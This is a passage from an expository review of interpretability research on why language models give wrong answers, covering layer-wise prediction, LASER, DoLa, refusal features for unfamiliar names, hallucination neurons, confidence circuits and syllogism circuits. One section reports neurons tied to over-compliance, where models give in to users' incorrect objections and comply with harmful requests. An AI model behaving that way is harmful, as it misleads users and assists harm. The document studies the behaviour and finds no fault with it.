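Marín then copied vectors from the correct run into the incorrect one, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the correct token's score returned. On a scale where 1 is full recovery, LLaMA-2 13B averaged about 0. Mistral 7B averaged 0.32 on the questions with a misleading cue, with a standard deviation of 0.96. StableLM-2 recovered fully at every layer, and Marín excluded that result as an artefact. He considers the other two results consistent with a process spread across many layers.

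This reading has a problem. The two runs differ only in their last token, which can't affect earlier positions. If the patch replaced that token's whole vector, as the paper describes, everything after the patch should match the correct run, and recovery should be complete at every layer, including the first. The near-zero results are therefore harder to explain than the one Marín excluded, although StableLM-2's score of 1.38 on control questions suggests some fault there too. Until someone repeats the test, it provides little evidence of where the difference between the runs arises.

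The experiment also doesn't show that late layers replace a correct answer. Showing this would require knowing which token ranked higher before Marín appended either one, a measurement he lists as future work.

### Layers that cancel part of the previous layer's output

Later layers might remove a correct answer because removing recent additions is part of what they normally do. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. If each layer only built on the previous one, the similarity should be zero or positive. Over about 100,000 tokens of text, it averaged about −0.2 in five of seven model families: Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2. Random vectors with as many dimensions as those in Llama 3.1 8B would almost never have a similarity below −0.1.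 When two neighbouring layers add vectors of equal length, a similarity of −0.2 means that the second cancels a fifth of what the first added.

Layers further apart showed no such opposition on average. To check whether a layer responds to its predecessor, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the predecessor's output. The next layer's opposition grew stronger when they doubled the output and weaker when they reduced it.

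The cancelling was also selective. The researchers calculated how each layer would respond to small changes in its input, and looked at the directions in which the previous layer had written most strongly. The later layer cancelled some of these almost completely and reinforced others by about half. The researchers propose, but did not test, that one layer writes several candidate features and the next, with more context, removes the unsuitable ones. At "202" in the number 1,808,202, for example, one layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only "million".

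Most of the evidence suggests that the cancelling is part of normal processing. It occurs on nearly all tokens of ordinary text. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of training, had appeared by 21% and then grew stronger, which would be surprising if it mostly did harm. It was more frequent on tokens whose meaning depends on context, such as numbers and line breaks. The study did not compare right answers with wrong ones, so it provides no evidence linking the cancelling to errors.

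Cancelling differs from final-layer suppression. It is strongest in the first two-thirds of the network and is absent from GPT-2, the model family in which Lv and colleagues studied the final layer most closely. Cancelling could still cause a particular error by removing the correct candidate. To test this, researchers would have to block it in a run that ends in a wrong answer and see whether the answer changes.

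The finding suggests that a word the logit lens ranks first at one layer may be a temporary candidate that the next layer removes as part of normal processing. If so, its disappearance is weak evidence that the model "knew" the answer and lost it. The case for overthinking is stronger when accuracy over a whole dataset falls after a critical layer, as it did with false labels, because removing unsuitable candidates should raise average accuracy.

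### Removing parts of late MLP weights

A more direct test is to remove something from the late layers and see whether the model becomes more accurate. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, did this with a method called LASER (layer-selective rank reduction). It relies on the fact that any weight matrix W is a sum of simple matrices, ordered by size:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

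Here u and v are vectors, and the numbers σ get smaller from one term to the next. LASER keeps the first terms and deletes the rest, sometimes more than 90% of all terms, without further training.

On CounterFact, trimming one late MLP matrix raised GPT-J's accuracy from 13.1% to 24.0%. Trimming early MLPs hurt performance, and trimming attention matrices helped little. The largest gains came on facts that appear rarely in GPT-J's training data. Llama 2 7B improved much less, from 35.6% to 37.6%. GPT-J did not improve on HotPotQA, a set of harder questions with longer answers.

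Before the change, GPT-J often answered these questions with a word such as "the" or "of". When Sharma and colleagues kept only the small terms that LASER normally deletes, the model produced either such words or wrong answers of the right type. They suggest that the matrix stores several conflicting answers, which together produce a generic word.

A related explanation, from Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, is that MLPs learn which words commonly follow the current one, while attention learns to use the wider context. Chen et al. trained a two-layer transformer on sequences where a trigger token was followed half the time by the correct token for that sequence and half the time by a fixed meaningless token. The full model gave the meaningless token a probability of about 50%, matching the training data. Without the second layer's MLP,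 the model gave the correct token a probability of about 98%.

They also used a simplified model to derive why the two components differ in this way. After one training step, the MLP's push towards the meaningless token is proportional to α, the token's frequency after the trigger. Attention's push is proportional to roughly α/N, where N is the vocabulary size. It therefore takes many more examples to stand out from noise, so the MLP learns the common continuation first.

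A real model, Pythia-1B, shows a similar pattern. Given "Madrid is located in", it assigned a probability of 0.499 to "the" and 0.079 to "Spain". After LASER, the probabilities were 0.027 and 0.300, so the intervention reversed the ranking of the two tokens as well as raising confidence in "Spain". But the full model's continuation was "the north of Spain", which names the right country but the wrong part of it. CounterFact accuracy depends only on the first token, so some of LASER's gain probably comes from making models state the answer immediately. Changing the prompt to "Madrid is located in the country of" also produced "Spain", without changing the weights.

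LASER can also make performance worse. GPT-J's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 4.8 to as much as 5.0. On grade-school math problems, Phi-3 improved from 56.0% to 66.1% with one worked example in the prompt, but fell from 82.7% to 82.3% with the usual eight. Llama-3.1-8B lost 2.2 points with eight examples. The deleted terms are evidently useful when the prompt already makes the task clear.

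Sharma and colleagues chose which matrix to trim, and by how much, by searching for the best result on a fifth of each dataset. They tested on the rest, so the gains are real. But the gains show only that trimming a particular late MLP helps on a given task, not that late MLPs generally displace facts. In the experiments with false labels, zeroing all of GPT-J's late MLPs barely changed accuracy, because attention heads caused most of the drop.

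### DoLa: subtracting an earlier prediction

DoLa, short for decoding by contrasting layers, starts from the opposite assumption, that later layers are more factual than earlier ones. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, illustrate it with a case in which "Seattle" is likely at every layer because it is a plausible kind of answer, while the probability of the correct "Olympia" grows in the upper layers. DoLa favours tokens whose probability has grown. It scores each candidate token x by

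F(x) = log q_N(x) − log q_M(x)

where q_N is the final layer's prediction and q_M is an earlier layer's prediction, read with the logit lens. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If "Seattle" goes from 0.40 to 0.45 and "Olympia" from 0.05 to 0.35, their ratios are 1.1 and 7. DoLa then gives "Olympia" 86% of their combined probability, although the final layer alone ranked "Seattle" first.

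DoLa considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability in the final layer. Otherwise, a nonsense word whose probability rose from one in a billion to one in a million would score very highly. For each token it generates, DoLa picks the earlier layer whose prediction differs most from the final layer's, within a range of layers that the researchers choose using validation data.

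The same formula makes the wrong answer more probable when late layers have displaced the right one. In the invented Canada example, the lens gave "Ottawa" 92% after layer 20, and the final layer gave "Toronto" 73%. Subtracting layer 20's prediction raises "Toronto" to 97%. The second rule would select layer 20 if it is within the permitted range, because it differs most from the final layer in the example.

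Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on four sizes of the original LLaMA model, using TruthfulQA. The table gives two of the benchmark's multiple-choice scores, in percent. MC1 is how often the model's top choice is the best answer, and MC2 is the total probability the model gives to true answers.

| Model | MC1, ordinary | MC1, DoLa | MC2, ordinary | MC2, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.6 | 32.2 | 40.6 | 63.8 |
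| LLaMA-13B | 28.3 | 28.9 | 43.3 | 64.9 |
| LLaMA-33B | 31.7 | 30.5 | 49.5 | 62.3 |
| LLaMA-65B | 30.8 | 31.1 | 46.9 | 64.6 |

DoLa moved a lot of probability towards true answers, but in the three larger models it hardly changed how often the best answer ranked first (MC1). Chuang and colleagues regard MC1 as the less stable score. The benefit extended to freely written answers, where a combined score for truth and informativeness rose by 12 to 17 points.

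The gains have not carried over well to other models. *Steering off Course* (2025) found that, outside the original LLaMA family and Pythia, most improvements were not statistically significant, and some scores for Qwen 2 7B and Llama 2 70B fell slightly. It also tested DoLa's premise by tracking the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers through the layers. Both started low and rose sharply at the same layer. In that case, the earlier prediction contains little information about which answer is right, so subtracting it can't help much. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes using attention to choose a better layer for the contrast, but this method still needs an earlier layer that favours the wrong answer more than the final layer does.

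### When each assumption holds

DoLa's assumption holds when a wrong answer, such as a famous city, is an early default and later layers add the specific fact. The assumption behind early exit, that a middle layer is more accurate, holds when the fact or category emerges first and later layers add something that competes with it. The clearest example is a prompt full of false labels. Neither method helps much when the right answer gains no advantage at any layer, or when the right and wrong answers rise together.

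The same late layers may also help on some questions and harm on others. *Wrong Before Right* (2026) studied questions on which the middle layers favoured a wrong answer and the late layers recovered the right one. Weakening the late layers exposed errors selectively on these questions, which is causal evidence that those layers had been correcting the errors. The effect was less clear when models wrote free answers to everyday scenarios, where the difference (50% against 36%) was not statistically significant. Some deduction circuits rely on later layers to fix an early mistake, so stopping such a model early would leave the mistake uncorrected.

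## Invented answers about unfamiliar names

If a model never learned a fact, it has no correct prediction for late layers to displace. The best it can do is decline to answer, but models often invent something instead. When researchers at Anthropic gave its model Claude 3.5 Haiku the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". Naming a sport is a reasonable way to predict text here, since sentences that begin like this nearly always end with one.

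In the usual chat format, the same model replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. Training it as a chat assistant had taught it to decline. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how the model declines and why it sometimes fails to.

### Features and attribution graphs

Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore try to rewrite the model's internal vectors as sums of features, which are directions that often correspond to one recognisable concept. A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that approximates a vector x from the residual stream as

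x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a feature's direction, and each a is how active that feature is. Training penalises the number of active features, so only a few features describe any one vector. Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, and the label can be wrong. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that optimism about sparse autoencoders has faded, but that their features control a model's output much better when researchers label them by a different method.

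Lindsey's team replaced Haiku's MLPs with a related tool that has 30 million features. This "replacement model" only approximates Haiku, so the researchers added error terms for each prompt to cover the difference. They then drew an attribution graph, which shows how the features active on that prompt raised or lowered each other and the output. The graph is a hypothesis about Haiku, and they tested it by changing the same features in Haiku itself.

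### A refusal that is on by default

In the chat version of the Batkin question, features related to sport raised the scores of sports, but a group of "can't answer" features had a stronger effect, which led to an apology. Features that are active in all kinds of chats fed directly into this group, which suggests that the model refuses by default. "Unknown name" features strengthened the refusal, and they too seem to be active for any name unless something inhibits them.

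When the prompt named Michael Jordan, features specific to him activated "known answer" and "known entity" features. These suppressed the "can't answer" group, and Haiku answered "Basketball".

Haiku made a real error when the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a member of their own team, it declined. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and no "known answer" features were active for Batson. Lindsey and colleagues propose that Karpathy's name was familiar enough to turn off the refusal even though the model had not learned the requested fact. A famous paper from his field was then a plausible guess.

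The table shows what happened when they changed the features.

| Question | Normal response | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Declines | Activate "known answer" features | Names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Inhibit "known answer" features | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Activate "unknown name" features | No refusal |
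| A paper by Batson | Declines | Activate "known answer" features | Invents an answer |
| A paper by Karpathy | Names the wrong paper | Strongly inhibit "known answer" features | Eventually declines |

Most of these results fit the proposed circuit, but the third does not. If "unknown name" features promote refusal, activating them should have made Haiku less willing to answer, but doing so was not enough to make it refuse. Lindsey and colleagues also had to change the features far beyond their original activations to get interesting effects. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

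The explanation of the Karpathy error also assumes that Haiku had not stored the title of any of his papers. If it had stored one but failed to retrieve it, the error would be a failure of recall as well as a failure to decline to answer.

### Limits of the replacement model

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, which they describe as a biased sample, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The examples show that such a circuit can operate in Haiku, but not how many of Haiku's invented answers occur because the circuit misfires.

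The replacement model also copies Haiku's attention patterns, so a graph can show what happened after a head read from Karpathy's name, but not why the head attended to it. This is a large gap in any account of factual errors, because attention heads carry out much of the fact extraction.

The method guarantees some of the agreement between graphs and interventions. When the researchers change a feature, they hold earlier layers at values that match the graph's predictions, so only later features and the final output can differ from those predictions. They therefore treat changes in Haiku's output as the most important evidence.

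### Known and unknown names in Gemma

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest. They then gave every feature from a set of sparse autoencoders a score:

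separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

A feature for unknown names must have the opposite sign. The researchers looked for features that separated known from unknown names well in all four categories, and found the best ones in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine" but not on "Michael Jordan" or "Yellow Submarine".

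The steering experiments added a multiple of a feature's direction to the residual stream at the name and at the tokens that end the user's message. On 100 questions about unknown names, adding the unknown-name direction made the 2-billion-parameter chat model refuse almost every time. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly, although it made the model invent facts about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

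The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had not been taught to refuse, yet their features affected refusals in the chat model. Chat training therefore seems to have connected refusal to a signal that already existed in the base model.

These features also affect recall. Attention heads that extract facts about a subject attended less to unknown names than to known ones. Adding the unknown-name direction to a known name reduced this attention, and adding the known-name direction increased it. An unfamiliar name may therefore lead to a wrong answer because these heads attend to it less, and also because early layers may fail to enrich it with any facts to extract.

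Ferrando and colleagues then looked only at questions that a chat model had answered, rightly or wrongly. In an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, one feature's activations before the answer separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 73.2, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. This result is more relevant to ordinary errors than the refusal experiments are, but they did not test whether the feature caused any of the errors.

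### Models that answer by default

Refusal is not the default in every model. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked a panel of models about names, including little-known ones. Some models often replied that they did not know, while others always produced a confident biography.

An unfamiliar name doesn't reliably trigger a refusal, even within one model. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters about made-up subjects in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, using 15 types of fact and 200 questions for each type. One model, for example, answered "United States" when asked which country "Tedoso Hall" is in. The type of fact made a large difference to how often the models invented an answer, which it should not have done if recognising the name were all that mattered.

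To explain this, they used real facts to fit one linear map for each type of fact:

predicted answer vector = W · (subject vector) + b

They then measured how much closer the map brought a new subject's vector to its answer's vector. The map worked well for the country of a landmark and the constellation of a star, and less well for the CEO of a company. The better the map worked, the more often models invented an answer instead of declining (correlations of 0.58 to 0.84). Lu and colleagues suggest that such a map can supply a plausible answer even when the model has stored nothing about the subject. They present the result as a correlation and did not intervene on the models. Constellations may be easier to guess than the names of executives, and the study's controls for the range of possible answers do not fully rule this out.

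Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, describe a different order of events from the one in Haiku. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable ones had no definitive answer or lacked the necessary evidence. Just before the model wrote its first token, they computed

margin = highest logit of a token that begins an answer − highest logit of a token that begins a refusal

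The sign of the margin matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases. The margin tended to be lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information about which questions they couldn't answer. But the margin still favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

The researchers next trained an adjustable gate on every attention head and MLP to find which ones usefully affected the margin. In a typical model, about 5% of components did. Those that promoted answering were concentrated in earlier layers, while those that promoted declining came later and were often too weak to reverse the preference. In Haiku, by contrast, the refusal is already active and familiar names switch it off. Both accounts may be right, since the models differ and a question can be unanswerable even when every name in it is familiar.

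Strengthening the components that favour declining mainly made the models less likely to answer any question, answerable or not. Multiplying these components' outputs by up to three cut the rate of answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the rate of refusals on answerable ones from 32.0% to 41.5%.

Removing the "commitment-promoting" components, which supposedly promote answering, made the models answer more. It switched 31.7% of decisions from declining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. Nguyen and colleagues had classified components by how differently they acted on answerable and unanswerable questions, not by their overall push towards answering. Removing them therefore damaged the models' ability to distinguish the two kinds of question, so the components' role is more complex than their name suggests.

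### Neurons associated with hallucination

Some researchers have looked for the source of invented answers in individual neurons, the small units inside an MLP. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, had six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters answer trivia questions ten times each. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without declining. At the words that gave the answer, they measured each neuron's share of its layer's output:

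contribution = length of the vector the neuron adds / length of the MLP's whole output

They then trained a classifier to predict wrong answers from these contributions, with a penalty that set most neurons' weights to zero. The neurons that kept a positive weight, fewer than one in a thousand, are the "H-Neurons". On new trivia answers, the classifier was right 70–84% of the time, compared with 56–68% for a classifier using the same number of random neurons. It also worked for questions about invented things in five of the six models. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, where it was right 43% of the time, compared with 51% for random neurons.

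The researchers also multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, give in to a user's incorrect objections and comply with harmful requests. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety. This would explain why a model invents an answer when a user expects one. But none of the four tests measured how often models made ordinary factual errors, so the evidence linking the neurons to such errors is still mostly correlational. Gao and colleagues say that suppressing or amplifying the neurons isn't enough to control hallucination.

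In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. They confirmed that a few neurons can predict errors, but the effects of changing them were small. Switching off nine neurons in Gemma lowered its accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%. In the medical model, switching off seven lowered accuracy on biomedical questions from 48.6% to 47.7%. Switching off random neurons from the same layers did not reproduce these effects, and the researchers take this as support for the selected neurons having a causal role.

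The drop in accuracy is a problem for that conclusion, because switching off neurons that cause wrong answers should not reduce the number of right ones. Accuracy may have dropped because Cavus and colleagues kept neurons with any non-zero weight, which could include some that signal a correct answer, whereas Gao and colleagues intervened only on neurons with positive weights. Accuracy alone also can't show whether some wrong answers became refusals, since both count as incorrect.

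The selected neurons weren't unique either. Of the 22 found in Gemma across three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron outside the selected set. When several neurons carry nearly the same signal, this kind of classifier tends to keep one of them somewhat arbitrarily. When Cavus and colleagues retrained the classifier on resampled data, the average overlap between the resulting sets was only 0.45 to 0.69, where 1 means identical. The neurons can therefore be useful for detecting errors without being the specific source of hallucination.

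### Stating confidence and choosing an answer

A model can also claim to be sure of an invented answer. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, studied this in two models with 3 billion parameters, from the Qwen and Llama families. Each model answered a factual question and then, in a second step, rated its confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers measured its preference for high ratings as

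average logit of high numbers (70 to 99) − average logit of low numbers (0 to 30)

The researchers replaced the model's confident wrong answers in the conversation with the true answers. In many cases this made the model less confident, and they used these cases to look for the components responsible. They found a small set, mainly in the middle and late layers. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, removed 74–79% of the preference for high ratings.

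A control experiment with Qwen showed that these components barely respond to whether an answer is true. The researchers took wrong answers the model had given, such as "architect" for Henry Feilden's occupation, and replaced them with the truth ("politician"), a plausible wrong answer ("priest") or something unrelated ("board game"). On average, the model's preference for high confidence ratings fell by 8.5 logits for true answers, 7.7 for plausible wrong answers and 8.7 for unrelated ones. The model was more confident in its own wrong answers than in any of the substitutes, including the true ones.

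This mechanism can't explain why the model answered "architect", because the model rates its confidence after giving the answer. Lowering the rating from 90 to 30 would warn the user but leave the wrong occupation in place. Haiku's "can't answer" features, however, compete with an answer before the model writes its first word, so they can prevent the answer from appearing.

Zhao and colleagues used the same method to find the components that support Qwen's factual answers. Only about three of the ten most important components for confidence were also among the ten most important for answering. This is further evidence that the two processes are largely separate, at least in Qwen.

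Steering the confidence components brought stated confidence much closer to accuracy. In Llama, the average gap between the two on one set of questions fell from 0.57 to 0.02. But this gap can close without the ratings showing which answers are right. For example, a model that is right 20% of the time and always reports 20% confidence has no gap. A standard statistical correction to the reported numbers reduced the gap to 0.008 without using any information about the circuit, so better calibration alone is weak evidence that the researchers have found the cause.

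### From steered errors to ordinary ones

Steering shows that a feature can make a model refuse or invent an answer, but researchers need evidence from errors that occurred without any intervention to show that the feature did this in an ordinary conversation. Ferrando and colleagues steered with vectors about twice as long as the residual stream itself, and a change that large could affect the output through routes that play little part in normal use.

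Ferrando and colleagues also ran a better test, which was to remove something already active. They altered the chat model's weights so that no component could write in the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply. This is good evidence that the direction contributes to ordinary refusals, but it doesn't show that a weak unknown-name signal causes ordinary invented answers.

The Karpathy example comes closer, because Haiku made the error on its own and the suspected features were active when it did. Inhibiting them replaced the wrong answer with a refusal. But inhibiting "known answer" features also disrupted the correct answer about Jordan, so they seem to support answering in general. The experiment suggests that the features were necessary for the error, but it doesn't explain why they were active for a question that Haiku couldn't answer correctly. Lindsey and colleagues don't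 establish how the model determines whether it knows an answer.

A broader test could compare many spontaneous errors about well-known people with correct answers about equally well-known people. If familiarity causes the misfire, "known answer" features should be about as active in both groups, and more active than when the model declines. Researchers could then reduce this activity only to the level normally seen in refusals, and count how many errors and correct answers disappear.

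## Errors in deduction and long calculations

Models also make mistakes on problems whose prompts contain everything needed for the answer. For example, if all A are B and all B are C, then all A are C, whatever the letters stand for. Reaching this conclusion requires no stored facts, so failed recall can't explain a wrong answer. In one closely studied case, the network begins to favour a wrong answer partway through its layers, and later layers correct it.

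### An early error and its correction

*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) studies how GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 384 attention heads, completes "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The expected answer is "C", and its main competitor is "B", the middle term that links the two premises. Answering "B" is logically valid because it repeats the first premise, but it doesn't use the second.

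The researchers built 90 such prompts from random capital letters and measured the logit of "C" minus the logit of "B". They then patched activations using two kinds of corrupted prompt. One replaced the second "B" with an unused letter, as in "All A are B. All D are C", which breaks the link between the premises. The other replaced every letter, which helped to show which heads carry each letter to the last position. From the results they propose four steps:

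1. The prompt ends with "A are", which also occurs in the first premise. Heads in layers 9 to 12 find this earlier match and copy what followed it, so the model starts to favour "B".
2. At the second "B", four induction heads in layers 5 to 7 look back to the first "B" and collect information about the repeated letter.
3. At "C", head 11.10 (layer 11, head 10) attends to the second "B" and writes a signal that lowers the logit of "B".
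4. Mover heads in layers 14 to 18 carry the information stored at "C" to the last position, and "C" overtakes "B".

The second step uses earlier layers than the first because the two happen at different positions in the text. At the last position, support for "B" appears from about layer 10 and support for "C" from about layer 14.

The evidence for the third step is fairly detailed. Kim and colleagues projected head 11.10's weights into the vocabulary and found that, for the 26 capital letters, it lowered the logit of whichever letter it attended to. Path patching showed that the head depends on the four induction heads from the second step. It works much like the copy-suppression heads in GPT-2 small, which also lower the score of a repeated word. (One of those heads happens to have the same number, but it belongs to a different model.)

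### Testing the circuit

Kim and colleagues tested whether the circuit was necessary by replacing the outputs of its heads with their averages, a few heads at a time. The preference for "C" shrank as they replaced more heads. To test whether the circuit was sufficient, they replaced the outputs of all the other heads instead, and the circuit's heads restored the model's original preference. The results held when they used numbers instead of letters or changed "All ... are" to "Each ... is".

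Both tests left the MLPs in place, so the circuit is sufficient only relative to other attention heads. Both also used averages over all the prompts. GPT-2 Medium chose "C" in only 67% of these problems, and the researchers didn't check whether head 11.10 was weaker in the other 33%. The circuit explains how the model can avoid repeating the first premise, but not why it often fails to do so.

Kim and colleagues tested GPT-2 Medium on all 15 forms of syllogism that are valid whatever their terms, and its accuracy ranged from 4% to 84%. The circuit was necessary and sufficient for all four forms on which accuracy reached 60%. On the four forms in which both premises end with the middle term, accuracy was 4%, 8%, 9% and 24%. One of these forms is "No A are B. All C are B. Therefore, no A are".

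If the proposed circuit is right, the model should make errors on these four forms. The phrase "A are" still occurs in the first premise, so the copying heads should still favour "B". But the second "B" now comes after "C", and attention can't reach later tokens, so head 11.10 can't detect the repetition when it acts at "C". The early error would then go uncorrected. This explanation is untested. A simpler one is that the model handles negative premises poorly, since all four forms contain one and the model also did badly on several other negative forms.

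Kim and colleagues found similar suppression in larger versions of GPT-2, two Pythia models and Llama 3.2 1B. In two small Qwen2.5 models, the suppression happens at the last position instead. The smallest Pythia models, with 70 and 160 million parameters, showed no stable pattern and performed very poorly.

### When beliefs affect the conclusion

People often judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, a tendency known as belief bias. Language models do something similar. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested showed significant belief bias, doing better when logic agreed with intuition. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) describes the behavioural evidence as robust but the mechanisms as poorly understood.

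To look for a mechanism, Kim and colleagues replaced the letters with words. Some prompts had true premises ("All men are humans. All humans are mortal") and others had false ones ("All pilots are people. All people are blond"). Removing the circuit weakened the model's preference for the valid conclusion in both cases. Keeping only the circuit restored much of the model's performance when the premises were true but not when they were false. The researchers infer that additional heads that encode world knowledge contaminate the reasoning.

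This result shows that other heads matter when the premises are false, but it doesn't fit the contamination idea very well. The sufficiency test removes those heads. If they mainly distorted the answer, the model should have done better without them, but it did worse. On balance, they seem to have helped the model reach the valid conclusion.

Another of their tests is better evidence of interference. The subject of the argument shouldn't affect whether the model prefers "mortal" to "humans". Changing the subject made no difference to this preference on average when the terms were letters, but when they were words, it lowered the preference for the right answer by 0.66 logits, about three times the original preference. The standard deviation was 1.27, so the effect varied a lot between prompts. The test confirms that the meaning of the words affects the result, but it doesn't identify the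 heads responsible.

Accuracy results for other models are also mixed. Llama 3.2 1B solved 100% of the letter problems, 81% of those with true premises and 70% of those with false ones, as belief bias would predict. Pythia-1B did better with false premises (43%) than with true ones (31%). The difference may come from how Kim and colleagues built the task. When the premises are true, the competing answer is also believable, since men, for example, are both human and mortal.

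*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) identifies "content-sensitive" attention heads in a newer model, Gemma 4 12B, and uses their activations to predict how accurately people reason about scenarios that differ only in a few words. The predictions explained most of the variation in people's answers, but the statistical model also included which scenario each prompt came from, which may account for part of the fit. The paper also compares the effects of ablating these heads with the effects of ablating random heads and heads that respond to abstract structure. It concludes that the content-sensitive heads are responsible for the similarity between the model and people.

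### Choosing premises and rules

Newer models usually write out their deductions step by step, so an error can occur at any token. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, searched for the attention heads responsible for individual steps in five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. A typical problem states that M is true, gives the rule "If M then N" among many others, and asks whether N is true. Worked examples in the prompt show the model how to name the premises, the rule and the resulting fact in each step.

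Most tokens in these written steps were easy to predict. The models' predictions were least certain when the next token determined which premise to select, whether to stop selecting premises, or which rule to apply. The problems were hard enough that Qwen3-8B got only about 65% of the steps right and Llama-3.1-8B about 50%.

To find the heads involved in each decision, the researchers changed a fact, rule or premise so that a different token became correct. They then copied activations from the original run into the corrupted one and computed

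sufficiency = (patched margin − corrupted margin) / (original margin − corrupted margin)

where the margin is the logit of the original token minus the logit of the token that the change made correct. For example, if the original margin is 4, the corrupted margin is −2 and patching raises it to 3.4, the sufficiency is 5.4/6, or 0.9.

Patching original values into about 3% of a model's heads during the corrupted run restored nearly all of the difference for selecting a premise or rule, and 60–85% for deciding when to stop. The opposite patch, which put corrupted values into the original run, largely removed the original behaviour. The researchers had chosen the heads using separate problems, and the results were similar with two more natural styles of written reasoning. Heads that read facts and rules from the prompt were in earlier layers. This function was spread across more heads, so others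 could often compensate when the researchers changed a few.

The decision heads also tended to be at different depths. In Llama-3.1-8B, the most important heads for matching a rule's conditions against known facts were in layers 13 and 14. Those for selecting a rule were in layers 17 and 28, and those for selecting a premise were in layers 18 and 30. The rule therefore comes before the premise in order of depth, but after it in the written answer. Nguyen and colleagues take this difference as a sign that the order by depth comes from the models, not the prompt format. But the models make these decisions at different tokens, so the order by depth doesn't show that a model makes them one after another in a single pass.

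When the researchers zeroed the top heads for all three decisions, again about 3% of the total, accuracy on individual steps fell almost to zero. Zeroing the same number of random heads in the same layers did much less damage. With the top heads zeroed, phi-4's accuracy on two established reasoning tests fell close to guessing, to 35% on ProntoQA and 41% on ProofWriter. The model still wrote its steps in the right format and correctly added each new fact to its list, but the facts were wrong.

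Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell less, though still noticeably in some models. The heads are therefore especially important for deduction, but they also affect other tasks. Nguyen and colleagues warn that part of the damage may be a side effect of zero ablation.

These experiments show that disabling the decision heads causes errors, but not that the same heads malfunction in the 35–50% of steps that Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B got wrong without intervention.

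### Studies that leave out the errors

Some experiments analyse only correct answers. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on prompts such as "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is". The models had to answer "True" or "False" without writing any steps first. The researchers paired each prompt with a second version in which they changed one fact to flip the answer, and analysed only pairs for which the model got both versions right.

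On these pairs, the facts mattered most in the early layers, the logical expression in the middle layers and the question in the late layers. This order held in all four models and also held when the expression came before the facts. In harder types of problem, the facts also continued to influence the answer in late layers (the average correlation with difficulty was 0.449).

When the facts came first, the filter kept about 75% of pairs for the two Qwen3 models but only 38% for Llama-3.1-8B and 35% for Mistral-7B. Random guessing would get both versions right 25% of the time, so the Llama and Mistral samples may include many lucky guesses. Chen and colleagues state that their results don't address how the models fail. A model might answer wrongly because it went through the same three stages with the wrong fact, or because it never went through them. The late influence of the facts could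 help the model solve harder problems or be a sign that earlier processing was incomplete. Comparing right answers with wrong ones might have shown which.

*A Implies B* (2024) asked models to answer a question about C with a short proof, given facts and rules such as "A or B implies C". Gemma-2-9B wrote correct proofs for 83% of the "or" problems, and Mistral-7B for 70%. When they failed, the first token of the proof was always wrong, such as "B" when the relevant true fact was A.

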